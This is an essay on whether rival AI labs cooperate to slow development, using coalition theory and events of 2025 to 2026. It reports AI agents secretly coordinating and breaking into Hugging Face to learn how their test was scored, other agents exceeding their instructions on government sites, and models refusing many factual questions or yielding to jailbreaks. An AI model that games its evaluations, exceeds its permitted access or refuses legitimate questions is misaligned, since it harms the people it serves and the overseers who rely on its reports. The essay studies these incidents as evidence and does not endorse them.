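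Refused deals are more ambiguous evidence of belief. Sutskever's decision to keep Safe Superintelligence independent looks principled because selling would have made him very rich at no risk. OpenAI's refusal of Musk's $97.4 billion bid is much less informative, because investors had valued the company at $157 billion four months earlier. Any board might have rejected that price, and Altman had personal reasons not to want Musk in charge.

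Belief does little to explain when people leave, since many held the same beliefs for years before they went. It also cannot explain Shazeer's moves or why some of Thinking Machines' founding group returned to OpenAI. These are ordinary job changes in an industry where a few hundred people have rare skills and several rich companies want to employ them.

When founders believe that they themselves should control AGI, as with Amodei and Musk, researchers cannot separate belief from ambition, because ambition alone would lead to the same choices. They would need to see what a founder does when serving the mission means giving up their own position, for example when a trustworthy rival is ahead and asks for help. OpenAI's merge-and-assist clause described such a situation, but it has never been tested.

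## When rival labs coordinate

The sociological explanation predicts that rival labs will work together only under an outside threat, while the rival explanation predicts that they will do so whenever it benefits them. Sociologists have studied when protest groups work together, and their findings suggest what to look for in the labs' record.

### Why protest groups form coalitions

In *Social movement coalitions*, Van Dyke and Amos (2017) reviewed studies of organisations that pooled resources for a shared goal while staying separate. They identified five influences on whether a coalition forms: personal ties between the groups, the way each group is organised, compatible beliefs, resources and the political environment. The political environment includes threats, which they consider among the strongest incentives to cooperate. In Cleveland, for example, chapters of the National Organization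 for Women had divided along class lines but campaigned together when opponents of abortion tried to close local clinics. Some coalitions end when the threat ends. An American antiwar coalition dissolved after Democrats won the White House, because many of its members had seen Republican leaders as the problem.

Nella Van Dyke's *Crossing Movement Boundaries* (2003) studied protests at American colleges between 1930 and 1990 and found that local threats led to joint protests by groups in the same movement, while larger threats that affected several kinds of people brought different movements together. In *Allies on the Road to Victory* (2002), Holly McCammon and Karen Campbell linked political threats to alliances between American suffragists and the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which campaigned against alcohol. Beliefs also affected these alliances, since the two groups stayed apart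 while they disagreed about the role of women and began to cooperate after the suffragists changed their argument to stress the special knowledge that women would bring to politics.

McCammon and Van Dyke compared earlier studies and found that compatible beliefs were sometimes enough to produce a coalition, even without a threat. This counts against a strict version of the sociological prediction. Van Dyke and Amos suggest that groups need more in common when they meet often and plan together than when they cooperate loosely. In the late nineteenth century, for example, farmers, temperance campaigners and a consumers' league all fought for pure food, for different reasons.

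By that standard, lab leaders could easily issue similar statements but would need much more agreement to jointly limit how fast they develop AI. They would also give up more than protest groups usually do, because a group can join a coalition and carry on with its main work, while a lab that agrees to slow down has to do less of that work.

### Cooperation before the slowdown calls

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and common standards, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The founders and several philanthropies created a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research, and in 2025 the member companies agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities. But the Forum cannot stop a member from training or releasing a model. In the terms that Bakke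 and colleagues used for nationalist movements, the Forum connects the labs without giving anyone authority over them.

The four companies announced the Forum five days after they and three others made voluntary safety promises to the White House. Regulation was already a realistic prospect, so the Forum may have been a response to a political threat.

OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025, when each tested the other's models and published the results. They gave each other access through the interfaces customers use, with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 model behaved about as well as Anthropic's models or better, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with simulated misuse, such as making drugs or biological weapons. All the models except o3 sometimes flattered users or agreed with them too readily.

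OpenAI found that Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them. The Claude models were easier than o3 to trick with some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. In tests of factual accuracy, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

The two companies did this without an obvious emergency, which is evidence against the prediction that labs need a threat to cooperate. Each let its closest rival publish faults in its models, but those models were already on sale, and neither company had to delay anything. They also kept competing. That August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI staff of breaking terms that bar customers from using Claude to build a competing product. Anthropic said OpenAI could still use Claude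 for safety evaluations, so both companies could keep testing separate from their commercial dispute.

### From the break-in to 12 September

The threat became much more concrete in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test. METR, the outside evaluator that examined OpenAI's records, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how OpenAI was scoring the test. OpenAI temporarily halted model development, and in August it said it would slow work on its new model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns.

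In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and left the industry. He had previously worked at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) recounts that he also said AI's builders sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Coxon's accusation gave neither company an advantage because he blamed both.

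Politicians responded quickly. The midterm elections were less than two months away, and legislators were begging the speaker to keep the House in session so they could act. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI.

On Saturday 12 September, the leaders of four labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei published an essay at 10 a.m. Musk endorsed it an hour later, Altman at 12:30 p.m. and Hassabis at 7 p.m.

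### What the leaders offered

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development (recursive self-improvement), which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He also feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet. He asked every leading lab to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, and acknowledged that Anthropic had experienced similar but less severe incidents.

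He proposed three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China.

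Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He thought an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk, but that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he thought a ban on narrow uses such as making biological weapons was the most feasible international agreement. Shared testing before release would be harder to agree on, and a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement harder still.

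The four leaders' contributions that day differed a good deal. A statement of support is easy to make and commits nobody. A unilateral step changes what one lab does, but the lab can usually reverse it. A binding agreement would penalize a lab that broke it.

| Leader | Response on 12 September | Concrete offer | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | Labs must improve AI more slowly | Outside evaluators inside Anthropic | One-sided step |
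| Musk, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | "Dario is right" | None | Statement |
| Altman, OpenAI | Agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" | Similar access for evaluators; no sale of shares to the public in 2026 | One-sided steps |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | "The direction is correct", with details to settle | None | Statement |

There was no binding agreement. Evaluators could make one easier to enforce, but their presence alone does not slow anything down. Altman's decision to keep OpenAI private gave the company more freedom to put safety work first, though he may also have had financial reasons. Musk's support is the hardest to rely on, because he also signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, then launched xAI a few months later.

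*Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) describes other technology leaders who resented the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their calls were "just another bid for regulatory capture" (an attempt to shape regulation for their own benefit).

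### Pauses, an accord and evaluators

OpenAI unilaterally paused training of its latest models hours after disclosing, on 25 September, that agents searching federal websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. In one case, the agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. The pause was OpenAI's second in three months, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in future.

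The pause shows that a leading lab can stop without a treaty or a promise from its competitors. But OpenAI was responding to failures of its own agents, so it had a reason to stop that its competitors lacked. It also decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough.

President Trump opposed a general slowdown. He told reporters that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and intended to stay there. But he accepted some cooperation on safety, and had just agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers.

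Trump took the same approach with the companies. On 29 September he and six AI firms signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord created no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala (2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) says the signatories left open the possibility of later legislation. Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

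Rivals signed the same document, which made the accord more than a set of similar statements, but it was much less than Amodei had asked for. The companies agreed on how to supervise their work, which most of them already claimed to do, and avoided the question of how fast to proceed.

Anthropic carried out its own first step. It had begun working with embedded evaluators by November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out a plan to give several outside organisations access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams. These organisations would monitor figures such as how much AI research was being done by AI, how well people could oversee AI agents, and how the company divided its computing power. Such figures could show whether a lab had really slowed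 down.

Without a law, though, Anthropic can end the arrangement, so Amodei's November essay proposed legislation requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace overall. He still rejected a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Someone who doubts that claim will find a slower race inadequate.

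Amodei also explained how a step taken by one lab might spread to others. When researchers choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and those companies usually become more interested in the practice. In this way, competition for staff promotes safety. It could explain why OpenAI so quickly promised to match Anthropic on evaluators, but it is less likely to persuade a lab to give up a lead.

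### OpenAI's limit and Anthropic's reply

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on 30 November, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and show adequate safeguards before each step up. The limits would rise over time. OpenAI presented them as a way to keep building smarter AI while people remained in control.

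Such a scheme needs a measure of ability that every lab accepts. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text before the later training that turns it into an assistant. The model reads a passage one word or piece of a word at a time and gives a probability to each possible next piece. If it gave the pieces that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, … , p_N, its average loss is

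L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

and its perplexity is e^L. Suppose a passage has four pieces and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. The loss is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, so on average the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options. A better model has a lower perplexity. A limit would therefore be a floor, and labs would promise not to go below it until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

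Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures going back to GPT-3.5. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes him acknowledging that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Labs rarely release such data, so the proposal required OpenAI to give something up, unlike a post endorsing somebody else's essay.

Anthropic replied four days later with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be, but thought it had drawbacks as the basis for a limit and that a complete system for pacing AI would have to offset them. He noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a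 model learns from rewards for doing tasks well.

A lab could therefore comply with a limit on loss alone and still build a much more capable agent, because two models with the same perplexity can differ greatly after reinforcement learning. Relying on reinforcement learning in this way might even make AI harder to control. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to score well, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have acted mostly to raise their score.

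The labs may also prefer different measures for competitive reasons, since a lab gains from a limit that its rivals will reach first. But both companies shared information that they normally keep secret, which suggests they were not trying to avoid an agreement. Kaplan had suggested in 2019 that Amodei's allies leave OpenAI and start a company. Seven years later, he answered OpenAI's chief scientist with data and an offer to collaborate, so the split had not made technical cooperation impossible.

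### Threat or shared belief?

The labs' leaders agreed about the danger long before they agreed to slow down. In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their companies raced for three more years, and the September 2026 calls to slow down came after a serious incident, a public resignation and sudden pressure from Congress, as the sociological explanation predicts.

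However, the break-in also changed some of the leaders' beliefs. Amodei thought a slowdown was pointless in 2023 but came to think it was necessary in 2026, partly because of the incident. Threat and belief are hard to separate in such cases, because new evidence of danger is a reason to change one's mind. The suffragists and temperance campaigners also needed both a threat and more compatible beliefs.

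The leaders faced a physical danger from AI and a political danger from legislators, and the timing does not show which influenced them more. Sacks called the statements a possible "election-season psyop", which implies that the labs would lose interest after the midterms. But OpenAI made its most detailed proposal almost four weeks after the vote, and Anthropic answered it in December. A month is too short to rule out political motives, since Congress could still pass a law, but the antiwar coalition shows how quickly an alliance can dissolve when its members no longer feel threatened.

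A common enemy often brings protest groups together. American labs see China as a common rival, but this gives them a reason to keep racing, because they fear that slowing down would let Chinese labs catch up. The effect of a threat therefore depends on whether cooperation would help against it.

The record supports a narrower claim than the original prediction. Labs shared test results in 2025 without an emergency, because doing so required little sacrifice. After a threat, they made more ambitious statements and took some unilateral steps that required greater sacrifice. Neither threat nor shared belief had produced a binding limit on speed by early December 2026.

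### Whose interests the calls served

Critics said from the start that the companies were acting in their own interest. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leader benefits if everyone slows down by the same amount. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open models and concentrate power in Anthropic. Trent calls the proposed slowdown a "moat", meaning protection for an established company against competitors.

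This objection gained support in July, when The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders "can't stand each other", were quietly lobbying together in Washington. They wanted government reviews of advanced models to cover lagging competitors such as Meta and SpaceXAI, and they warned about Chinese open models. Some of the competitors wanted the reviews to concentrate on OpenAI and Anthropic because those two had the most capable models. Each side could give safety reasons for a position that also served its own interests.

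Experts told the Associated Press in September that OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to be seeking public favour and the power to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Musk also had a commercial tie to Anthropic, which rents data-centre capacity from him.

The accusation that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic's lead does not explain why rivals such as Musk and Altman agreed with him, since they would have had little reason to help Anthropic stay ahead. A better version of the objection is that all the labs could gain. They spend enormous sums to keep up with one another, and a joint slowdown would let each spend less without falling behind. They could also hope for milder regulation than Congress would otherwise impose. The rival explanation predicts this kind of cooperation for mutual advantage.

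However, self-interest does not make the proposals bad. An agreement that suits every lab is easier to keep than one that depends on sacrifice. It is more useful to ask whether outsiders can check what the labs do and whether the rules would bind the companies that wrote them. Embedded evaluators provide a fairly good check if they are free to publish what they find, but a voluntary accord does little to bind the companies. Karpf's objection to letting the industry regulate itself applies whether or not Amodei is sincere.

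### What now stands in the way

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for an AI slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver from antitrust law so that labs could hold safety talks. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver before working on safety.

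The Sherman Act of 1890, a US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but companies may act alike if each decides independently. The Supreme Court ruled in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that a lawsuit alleging such an agreement must include facts that suggest one, not just similar conduct. The leaders' four statements came suspiciously close together, but three of them were public replies to an essay that anyone could read, so the subscribers will probably need evidence of a private understanding.

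An actual agreement to slow down would carry more antitrust risk, even if the labs made it for good reasons. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Courts and regulators have reason to be suspicious of such arguments. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using joint research on pollution controls to delay introducing them, and the companies settled. An AI lab could similarly call a delay a safety measure when it mainly wanted to save money.

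The law is a serious obstacle to Amodei's second step, a joint limit on speed, but not to his first. Companies can generally lobby the government together, and a lab can admit evaluators or pause its own training without a competitor's consent. Pachocki's proposal may be easier to defend than a joint agreement, because Kaplan describes it as one that labs could adopt individually. But if each lab made its promise conditional on the other labs' promises, those promises would begin to look like a contract.

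Competition keeps the labs from slowing down alone, because a lab that does so may lose customers, staff and investors to those that continue. The government could solve both problems by requiring every American lab to slow down, but the White House opposed that, and a domestic law would not bind Chinese labs. These obstacles would exist even if Altman and Amodei trusted each other completely.

Distrust still affects what kind of agreement they could accept. Amodei left OpenAI partly because he thought Altman's promises did not hold, so he is unlikely to rely on a private assurance that OpenAI has slowed down. Embedded evaluators would let each lab rely on an outsider's report instead of its rival's word. Public quarrels continued during the technical cooperation. OpenAI published its proposal for common limits days after Altman and Amodei argued in the press over human control of AI, and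 less than two weeks after safety researchers and others jointly declared Anthropic unsafe.

Law, competition and government policy are enough to explain why no binding agreement existed by December. They also make it hard to tell how much ideology matters, because the labs have never had a lawful, enforceable deal to refuse. A waiver that covered limits on speed, and evaluators whom all the labs accepted, would make such a deal possible. If the labs still could not agree, distrust and their different ideas about who should control AGI would become much more likely explanations.
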